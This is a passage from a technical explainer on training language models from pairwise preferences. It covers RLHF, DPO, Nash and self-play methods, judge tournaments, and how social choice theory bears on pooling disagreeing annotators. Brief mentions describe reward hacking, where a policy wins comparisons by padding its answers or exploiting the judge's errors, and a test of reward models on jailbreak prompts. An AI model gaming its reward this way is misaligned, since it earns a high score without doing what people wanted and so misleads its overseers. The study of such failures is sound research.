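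A learner can need far more data when it doesn't see the reward at each step. Chen and colleagues describe a two-step task with a reward function that has d parameters. A learner needs about d²/ε² trajectories if it sees per-step rewards, but a number exponential in d if it sees only total rewards. Comparisons of whole trajectories contain no more information than the totals, so they should be no better in such a task. In this analysis, learning from comparisons takes more data mainly because they judge whole trajectories at once, and replacing a number with "this is better" adds comparatively little.

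"Equivalent" here refers to how the bounds grow, and their constants can differ greatly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one answer gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about the difference between two scores, where p is the preference probability. This is 0.25 for two equal options but 0.0066 for a difference of 5, so measuring the larger difference equally precisely takes about 38 times as many comparisons. A learner that has to estimate the size of a difference should therefore ask about options that are close together. If it only has to identify the better option, comparing options that are far apart should give more reliable answers, as Sun and colleagues found with their simulated judge.

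## How do these methods relate to the human-feedback training of language models?

Training language models on people's comparisons of their answers is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF learns a reward function, as in the previous section. Several newer methods instead use a pairwise preference model and reward a response according to the votes it wins.

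### The pipeline and its parts

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe the classical pipeline, which starts from a language model that can already answer prompts:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and have annotators mark the better one in each pair.
2. Train a reward model r(x, y), a network that reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section.
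3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β·KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the language model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before step 3. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, with weight β. This penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the annotators compared, where the reward model is most likely to be right.

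When a language model is trained on human feedback, the prompt is the state, a whole response is the action, and the model is the policy. The response ends the task, so there are no later states to consider, and a better action now is also better in the long run. Chen and colleagues note that people judge entire outputs, not individual tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. One can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. A comparison of two responses is then a trajectory preference, and the credit assignment problem returns. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes some early document-summarising systems whose actions were between a token and a whole response in size. The state was the summary so far, and the action was the choice of the next sentence to copy from the document.

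Training a separate classifier for each pair of actions is infeasible here because it would take too much memory and training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of just 20 tokens. All responses must therefore share one network, which can generalise from their text, something actions such as "operate" and "wait" lack. The reward model in step 2 is a shared network of Tesauro's kind, and the alternative is a shared network that takes both responses as input together. Voting must also be limited to a small sample of responses, because no program can count votes over 10⁹⁴ candidates.

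### Two overlapping names

The name RLHF came after "preference-based reinforcement learning" and at first referred to the same idea. Kaufmann and colleagues find the two terms hard to separate. Christiano and colleagues used the older name for their method, but other researchers often cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF. People tend to associate RLHF with reward models and deep networks, and the older name with learning a policy directly.

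Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category, which includes comparisons and rankings but also numerical ratings, corrections, advice about actions, and comments in ordinary language. Aggarwal and colleagues use the term only for the pipeline above with its single-number reward model. So a system that chooses responses by vote, using a model of human preferences, is RLHF by the first definition but not the second. If a language model makes the comparisons instead of people, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

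*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), which studies reward learning for language models, lists label ranking and dueling bandits among its antecedents and cites the 2008 paper by Hüllermeier and colleagues.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective in step 3 has an exact solution for any reward function:

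π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β·log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the annotator preferred y₁ to y₂:

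−log σ( β·log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β·log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] ).

The expression inside the logarithm is a pairwise classifier that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs a preference probability. Its only adjustable part is the language model. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so the classifier outputs one half for every pair. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses have 100 tokens. If training makes every token of the preferred response 5% more probable and every token of the rejected response 5% less probable, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of (1.05/0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 22,000. The classifier then gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%. Because the loss depends only on the ratio, it also falls when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

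DPO inherits the Bradley–Terry assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) splits this into two assumptions, that preferences depend only on differences in reward and that they are transitive, and says that both fail in practice. The earlier three-action example (0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for A over C, 0.95 for B over C) shows one consequence. If A, B and C are responses with equal probability under π_ref, and each pair is compared equally often, the DPO policy with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.52 and 0.14, the same values that pairwise coupling produced. With β = 0.1, it gives B about 99%, although annotators prefer A to B.

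### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) keeps the pairwise model. Its preference model, P(y ≻ y′ | x), takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Developers can start with a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better, then refine it on human comparisons. The preferences it represents need not be transitive.

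Without a score to maximise, the training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π that does best against its worst opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts. This is a game between two players with opposite interests, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing policy. The two players have the same options, so the solution wins at least half the time against every other policy. Such a policy always exists if it may choose at random.

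For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, the solution mixes all three equally. To see that no other mix works, let the policy choose them with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). An opponent that always answers A then wins with probability

0.5·p(A) + 0.6·p(B) + 0.4·p(C) = ½ + 0.1·(p(B) − p(C)).

This exceeds one half unless p(B) ≤ p(C). By the same calculation, an opponent that always answers B gains unless p(C) ≤ p(A), and one that always answers C gains unless p(A) ≤ p(B). All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal.

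When the majorities differ in size, the mix is uneven. In Hastie and Tibshirani's cycle, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.7 and C beats A with 0.6. The solution chooses A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. Weighted voting and a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair both rank A first, but C gets the largest share of the mix because it is the only response that beats A. A policy that always answers A loses to C 60% of the time.

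This robustness matters if there is an opponent. A user who receives one answer may care more about getting A, which has the highest average win rate (Borda score), than about whether a rival policy could exploit it. The two criteria can conflict even when one response beats all the others, because the Nash solution is then that response, the Condorcet winner, which may not have the highest Borda score.

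Munos and colleagues' second argument for pairwise models is that a reward model's best fit depends on which policy produced the responses, as in the earlier example where extra comparisons of A with B reversed their scores. The ideal preference model doesn't depend on the policy, because the probability that people prefer y to y′ is the same however the pair was chosen. Developers could therefore keep the preference model from one round of training and add to it in the next. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that, with limited data, the learned model will still be better for responses similar to those in its training data.

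To find the equilibrium, the Nash-MD algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. It uses the preference probability as the reward. For small problems with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy itself provably converges to the equilibrium. Many other methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which is awkward when each policy is a large language model.

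The method was tested on summarising online posts, with a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

| Training method | Against the starting model | Against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0 | – |
| Opponent is the current policy | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| Blend, 12.5% starting model | 98.2 | 59.8 |
| Blend, 37.5% starting model | 98.7 | 56.1 |
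| Blend, 75% starting model | 96.5 | 28.4 |
| Opponent is the starting model | 94.3 | 14.8 |

The best blend beat RLHF about 60% of the time, but Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better. The reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality, and nobody tuned the settings for each method separately. The table gives better evidence about how the choice of training opponent affects the model. Training against a fixed, weak opponent produced the weakest model, and every model beat that opponent so often that the results in the first column differ little.

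### Win rates as votes

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pursue the same solution with a simpler reward. Their method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several responses or trajectories from the current policy, compares each with the others, and rewards each by its average win rate. With n samples, the reward of response yᵢ is

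(1/(n − 1))·Σ P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ | x), summed over every j other than i.

This is the weighted vote count k(s, a) divided by n − 1, except that the candidates are sampled from the policy rather than taken from a fixed list of actions, so responses the policy produces more often also appear more often as opponents.

Because of that change, repeated voting can end with a different winner from a single vote. In the three-action example, if the policy starts by picking A, B and C equally often, the first updates favour B, which has the highest win rate, as before. These updates also make C rarer, which shrinks B's lead because that lead comes from easy wins over C. A's win rate minus B's is 0.05 − 0.45·p(C), where p(C) is C's share of the samples. Once p(C) falls below one ninth, A's share starts to grow relative to B's, and without a penalty for leaving the starting model, A eventually becomes the winner.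 Self-play behaves rather like the earlier procedure of removing the action with the lowest weighted count and recounting.

In the 60% cycle, the policy may keep shifting from one response to the next, because whichever response is most common gives an advantage to the one that beats it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies still approaches the equal mix. They also prove that reward-based RLHF and DPO cannot find the Nash solution for every set of preferences. They suggest that a reward model might come close if developers keep retraining it on the latest responses, because its scores then also depend on how a response compares with those of the current policy.

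They tested this with control tasks and artificial judges, not with language models. Both methods could query the judge throughout training.

| Judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences among three options | Self-play came very close to the Nash mix, and the reward model usually settled on one option |
| Prefers the higher true reward | Self-play matched or beat the reward model |
| The same, with random errors | Similar on some tasks, and self-play noticeably worse on others |
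| Wants high reward, but little in the last quarter of the trajectory | Self-play succeeded consistently, and the reward model often struggled |

Reward models did better in the tests with random errors because a reward model is fitted to many comparisons at once, which averages out their mistakes, while self-play in these tests used each noisy answer directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that self-play might do as well with a learned preference model, but they did not test this.

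### Judges and tournaments

Since 2025, several research groups have used language models as pairwise judges during training. A typical system samples a group of responses to one prompt and trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with a positive result become more probable, and the rest become less probable.

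Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that scoring each response separately works badly here. As the policy improves, its responses become similar, and a judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. They found that the judge's repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as its scores for different responses. GRPO then amplifies this noise by dividing by the small standard deviation of the scores.

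One remedy for noisy rewards is to hold a tournament among a group of responses and reward each by its final rank, from 1 for the first to 0 for the last. In the most thorough format, a round robin, every response is compared with every other and scored by the share of comparisons it wins, which is plain voting among the samples. Ranking doesn't remove the noise, because eight equally good responses still receive eight different rewards from 0 to 1. A tournament can help only if the judge is more reliable when it compares two responses side by side than when it scores each alone.

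A round robin among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues tried formats that need fewer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips, and two other language models compared its plans with reference plans.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 responses | Win rate against references |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Each response against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
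| Swiss system (opponents with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded format first compares each response with an anchor response, then uses the results to set the pairings so that strong responses do not knock each other out early. It did almost as well as the round robin with half as many comparisons. The test had 250 tasks, so the sampling error is around three percentage points and the order of the top three formats is uncertain.

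Their larger comparison was with GRPO and a relative of it, GSPO, both trained on separate scores.

| Test | No RL | GRPO | GSPO | Seeded tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| Research reports, win rate | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research reports, share of valid answers | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 80.3 |

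These gaps are large, but they do not isolate the effect of pairwise judging. The tournament judge also received the model's reasoning and tool use, such as searches, while the judge for the other two methods received only the final answer. The win rates for research reports also exclude invalid answers, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 reports. The writing tests are probably the fairest of the three, and they showed an advantage of about seven points.

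Later work varies the tournament format. *ArenaFlow* (2026) keeps the seeded tournament and passes its result down to parts of each trajectory. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has a judge pick a fixed number of winners from small groups, and repeats the tournament with new random draws to reduce the effect of a single unlucky draw.

Language-model judges, like the unconstrained shared networks described earlier, can change their verdict when the two responses swap places. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model judges its own moral arguments by comparing all 28 pairs among eight responses in both orders, for 56 judgments per prompt. If the verdict flips with the order, the pair counts as a tie. This removes the contradiction, but even a perfectly consistent judge can be wrong. The paper's subtitle describes the trained models as "decisive but pliable".

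*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model on pairwise rewards without any human preference data. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The result is useful because the judges were human, but it doesn't show that scalar rewards would have done worse, since the comparison was with the original model.

Full training runs are expensive, which limits this kind of evidence. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that the strongest test of a judge would be to train a separate policy with it. The paper instead has each judge pick the best of eight existing responses in a knockout, and another model grades the winners. This tests whether a judge picks good responses, but not whether a policy trained with the judge would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

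### What a single score still offers

Scalar scoring takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison. In Aggarwal and colleagues' count, scoring n responses individually takes n judgments. Choosing one response at random and comparing every other response with it, in both orders, takes 2(n − 1), and comparing all pairs in both orders takes n(n − 1). For eight responses, the totals are 8, 14 and 56, and for 64 they are 64, 126 and 4,032. A scalar model can also score a single response, while a pairwise model needs at least two for each prompt.

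A reward model is also easier to reuse and check. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, developers can test it in isolation. Where the model is accurate, its scores remain comparable as the policy changes. Win rates within a group always average one half, so they cannot show whether the policy has improved, and an answer can rank first in its group even when every answer is bad.

This fixed target should make training more stable. With a win-rate reward, every change in the policy also changes its opponents, so the policy can cycle when preferences are cyclic. A policy can exploit either kind of reward, however. Munos and colleagues hope that optimising preferences directly will help avoid reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what people wanted, but a pairwise judge also makes errors, and a policy can learn to win comparisons by, for example, writing longer answers.

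A pairwise model, however, can represent preferences that no score can. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which trains a pairwise judge for writing tasks, cites earlier findings that learning from comparisons is generally more stable than direct scoring and captures finer distinctions. The objective also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), one can estimate how often one policy's responses beat another's without it, provided the data cover the kinds of response that matter.

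Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the policy, with rewards from either an 8-billion-parameter scalar model or a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it answers. The judge led to better results in mathematics and in following instructions. But it was four times as large as the scalar model, and they had trained it to score responses one at a time, so its success is little evidence for or against pairwise comparison. They found that the judge had to be considerably stronger than the policy, and that it worked best when its training data came from the policy's responses.

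### Several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine them, as Christiano and colleagues did. Averaging the scores and taking a vote can give different results. If two models each score response A one point above B, and a third scores B five points above A, the average favours B by one point but a vote favours A by two to one. Averaging lets one badly scaled model determine the outcome. Voting prevents this, but it ignores each model's confidence and can produce cycles, as it did with the three search engines. Swamy and colleagues note that ensembles apply equally to preference models, though they used none in their experiments.

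### Pairwise judges beside automatic checks

Many tasks do not require a preference model. If a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, developers can reward correct responses directly. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues describe it and RLHF as the two typical ways to train a language model after its initial training on text.

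*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes a system that uses both checkable rewards and pairwise preferences. Fixed rules check logic, code and instruction following, and a model checks answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, a pairwise judge compares each response with a fixed reference, and the probability of winning becomes the reward. The developers trained this judge on selected preference pairs with a loss like that of a scalar reward model. They also added a length penalty, which they say kept responses from growing excessively long. This is one example of a pairwise preference model used in a released system, and it doesn't establish how common the arrangement is.

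Using a fixed reference reduces computation because each response is compared with only one opponent. It also turns the pairwise model back into a scalar one, in which each response's score is its chance of beating the reference. The resulting ranking cannot have cycles, but it depends on the choice of reference. In the three-action example, if the reference is the poor response C, B scores 0.95 and A scores 0.55. If the reference is A, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45.

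Automatic checks can fail too. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are formulas or matrices, which can be written correctly in many forms. The model's average score over several tests was 13.3 before training. It rose to 16.3 with a rule-based checker and to 31.8 with a large language model as the checker. With a small checking model, it fell to 9.5, even though that checker had agreed with human judgments on 83% of a set of difficult cases.

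## Whose preference is recovered when people disagree?

A preference probability of 0.55 may describe one wavering judge who chooses A over B 55% of the time, or a hundred people with fixed preferences, 55 of whom prefer A. Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one model to them all. The pooled data look the same whether they come from a single preference that is hard to measure or from several different ones.

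### The three-action example as a population

The distribution over rankings that produced the three-action example can describe groups of people:

| Share of people | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | B | C |
| 5% | A | C | B |
| 45% | B | C | A |

The first two groups prefer A to both B and C, which gives 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 for each pair. The first and third groups prefer B to C, which gives 0.95. As before, A is the Condorcet winner, while weighted voting and a reward function fitted to equal numbers of comparisons choose B.

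The argument for A is that 55% of people rank it first, so a system that answers B overrules most of its users. The argument for B is that 45% of people rank A last and only 5% rank B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. It also repeats the classic criticism that the Borda rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

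Pairwise comparisons can't show how many people rank B last. If 55% of people ranked the options ABC, 40% BCA and 5% CBA, all three pairwise shares would be unchanged, but nobody would rank B last.

Rankings don't show how much people care, which would help in choosing between A and B. B seems the better answer if A's supporters barely distinguish the two and everyone else finds A unacceptable, but with the same rankings, A seems better if its supporters need it and the others would hardly mind it.

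### Differences that the data do not record

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judges' answers but is not an input to the model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following. They prove that the earlier link between fitted scores and Borda scores still holds when each preference probability is an average over the hidden context. Training an ordinary reward model on pooled answers therefore in effect combines the judges' preferences by Borda count, even if the developer did not intend it.

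As before, the result requires that every pair be compared equally often and that each option have its own unconstrained score. The proof also assumes unlimited data. Real reward models satisfy these conditions only roughly. Penalizing large squared scores doesn't change the ranking. In Halpern and colleagues' version, some options may come up more often than others, and an option's Borda score becomes its chance of beating a typical candidate. The winner then depends partly on which candidates the developer sampled.

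### Many slight preferences against a few strong ones

Suppose 80 people would each gain one more unit of benefit from X than from Y, and 20 people would each gain ten more from Y than from X. X wins 80% of the comparisons, even though its supporters would gain only 80 units in total and Y's supporters would gain 200.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the customers' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which greatly harms the students who need it.

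The problem can arise even when the majority is right about every pair. One of their proofs uses these utilities:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats B and C with 60% of the votes in each comparison, and B beats C with 90%, so the majority in each pair prefers the option with the higher average utility. But the fitted reward function ranks B first, because the weighted counts are 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C. If the first group valued A at 3.5 instead of 10, every comparison would have the same result, but A's average utility would fall to 2.1 and B would be the best choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has.

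The Borda ranking does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, such as a bell curve of the same width. A polarising option like A breaks this condition because opinions vary much more about A than about B or C.

An option's Borda score depends only on the share of other options that each person ranks below it, so a strong preference counts no more than a slight one. This isn't always a fault, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Adding up utilities also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, which is a moral and practical judgment that comparisons can't supply.

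### A range of scores for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and predicts that

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Training maximises the probability of the recorded answers. In the other version, the model spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

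For the three-action example, suppose A has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 100, while B has a mean of 2.33 and C a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The predicted probabilities are then 0.55 for A over B, 0.56 for A over C and 0.95 for B over C, which are almost exactly right. A has the highest mean, but its large standard deviation shows that people disagree about it. A developer who ranks options by their means will choose A. A cautious developer might rank them by their 1st percentile scores, which are about −218 for A and 0 for B, and so choose B. The developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement that the method reveals.

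The researchers tested the method on pairs of responses from conversations with an AI assistant. Human judges had been told to pick the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. Because a model could guess from the prompt which instruction the judges had followed, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They measured the jailbreak rate, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

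| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

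The lower jailbreak rates came entirely from ranking responses by the cautious 1% score. Without it, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. With 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is probably real, but the fall to 20.3% could be chance. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, and they studied disagreement between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values.

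The method was better at detecting the mixture of instructions. In the mean-and-spread version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the training labels were about helpfulness only, 77% when they were about harmlessness only, and 53% when the two were mixed. Such a drop would give a developer reason to look for an unrecorded difference between judges.

### How much average utility training can lose

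*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that users' average utility is always at least half of the best possible average.

They assume that each user assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1 and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. A larger β means more consistent answers. As with a single Bradley–Terry judge, how often people make mistakes then gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If the 100 people in the example of X and Y answered this way, with differences of 1 and 10 after multiplication by β, X's share of wins would fall from 80% to 58%.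 X would still win because the logistic function flattens out, so someone who cares ten times as much can't be ten times as consistent.

If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. To get a sense of scale, Gölz and colleagues suppose that users pick their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

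An example based on the proof shows where the bound comes from. Suppose 19% of users value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When β is 4.6, every option, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. A learner therefore can't identify the special option from the comparisons, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of each of the others is 0.08.

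The table gives the results for different training methods. The limit sets how far training may move the policy from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Method | Distortion with no limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | equals the bound (2.34 at β = 4.6) | equals the bound |
| RLHF and DPO | above the bound, at most its square (5.5 at β = 4.6) | can grow exponentially with β |

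If training must keep the model close to its old behaviour, RLHF can even have unbounded distortion when the developer doesn't draw the two options in each pair independently. For example, suppose β is again 4.6, 95% of users value response X at 1, Y at 0.2 and Z at 0, and the other 5% value Z at 1 and X and Y at 0. Y wins 4.8% of its comparisons with X, while Z wins 5.9% because the 5% strongly prefer it. If users compare Y and Z with X a hundred times as often as with each other, the fitted reward for Z will be higher than for Y, although Y's average utility is 0.19 and Z's is 0.05. This would be harmless if the model could answer X, but if the starting model almost never produces X and must stay close to its old behaviour, training will shift probability from Y to Z.

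Nash learning avoids this failure because its policy has to win at least half the time against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. This is a good argument for it, but the guarantee concerns the worst case. In the three-action example, Nash learning picks A, so RLHF does better if B has the higher average utility. The exponential result also depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

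### Choosing the rule on purpose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule openly, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. To show why the choice matters, they give an example with 23 voters, of whom four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

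- The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs finds a cycle, since A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and B wins.

Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options without regard to the others. Developers can't avoid this problem, or the disagreement among reasonable rules, by ignoring social choice theory, because training on pooled answers already applies a rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent systems replace the judges' answers on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the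 reward model. This looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts majority wins as plain voting does. In the three-action example, it would change the winner from B to A.

Social choice theory can also show which faults of a voting rule matter in a given setting. Two options are clones if everyone who prefers one of them to some third option also prefers the other to it. Conitzer and colleagues note that clones badly affect the Borda count, and that near-identical responses may be common when people compare a chatbot's answers. B and C are clones in the three-action example because every group ranks them next to each other, so C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B. B wins the weighted vote only because C is on the list. This seems a strong reason to prefer A when the options are sampled text, since the number of paraphrases is not evidence of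 what people want.

Judges may also answer strategically. In the example, half of the population ranks the options ABC. If enough of them, more than 30% of the whole population, claimed to prefer C to B, A would overtake B in the weighted vote. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards such misreporting, but the choice of rule can still help. Suppose two people rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

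They propose several ways to make the rule explicit. A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and a chosen voting rule could combine the rankings before training. Alternatively, a model could predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, and the developer could combine the predictions for a representative sample of the public. On controversial questions, the system could present several answers together. They report no experiments testing these proposals. Even a fair rule can't correct for asking the wrong people, as in the Pell Grant example, where most of the customers were well-off.

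### Rewards that contradict everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two basic requirements, or axioms. Pareto optimality requires the reward function to rank one option above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward function to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward function can produce it.

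When every option has its own free score, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the first axiom but, as the three-action example shows, not the second. Ge and colleagues study linear reward functions, which score each option by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting such a function with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both axioms, even when everyone gives a complete ranking.

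A smaller version of their counterexample has four options with two features each. For 70% of people, each unit of the first feature is worth 1 and each unit of the second is worth 4. For the other 30%, the values are −1 and 0.

| Option | Features | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 1.07 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.65 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
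| d | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers d to c, but the fitted reward is lower for d than for c. This happens because the fit has only two weights, and their values, about 0.42 and 0.23, mainly reflect the 70–30 split over the other pairs.

The error is tiny, and c and d are nearly the same option, so the example doesn't show that such violations do much harm. Large reward models are also more flexible than this one and learn their features. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

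They do offer a rule that satisfies both axioms. It starts with the options that a linear reward function can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the most pairwise majority wins. It fills the remaining places in the same way. The rule uses only which side has the majority on each pair and which preferences are unanimous, so, like plain voting, it ignores the size of each majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning linear rewards that violated the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model, on both artificial and real preference data.

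### Modelling people separately

If a developer records who gave each answer, a model can learn how people differ. Even two answers per person help. In the three-action example, 5% of people in the first population prefer both A and C to B, and nobody in the second does. The pooled comparisons are identical, but the developer can tell the two populations apart by looking at pairs of answers from the same person. With many noisy answers from each person, a learner could also estimate how much that person cares, if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

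Gölz and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. Some group people into clusters, learn a reward function for each, and train the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off cluster. Poddar and colleagues (2024) infer hidden variables for each user from that user's comparisons, so the language model can adapt to the person. Chen and colleagues (2024) place users in a shared space of preferences, where a few answers are enough to locate a new user.

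When a method protects the worst-off cluster, its choice depends on how it draws the clusters. Suppose that in the first population an option is worth 2 points to people who rank it first, 1 if second and 0 if last. With two clusters, one for everybody who ranks A first and one for the rest, A's lowest average is 0, in the second cluster. B's is about 0.9 and C's about 0.1, both in the first, so B wins. With three clusters, one for each ranking, the 5% who rank B last have as much influence as the 45% who rank A last. Every option is then some cluster's last choice and scores 0, so the rule can't choose between them.

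When each user can have a separate answer, personalisation avoids the conflict by giving A to some people and B to others. Personalisation doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate AI systems for different groups, but warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might conflict with each other.
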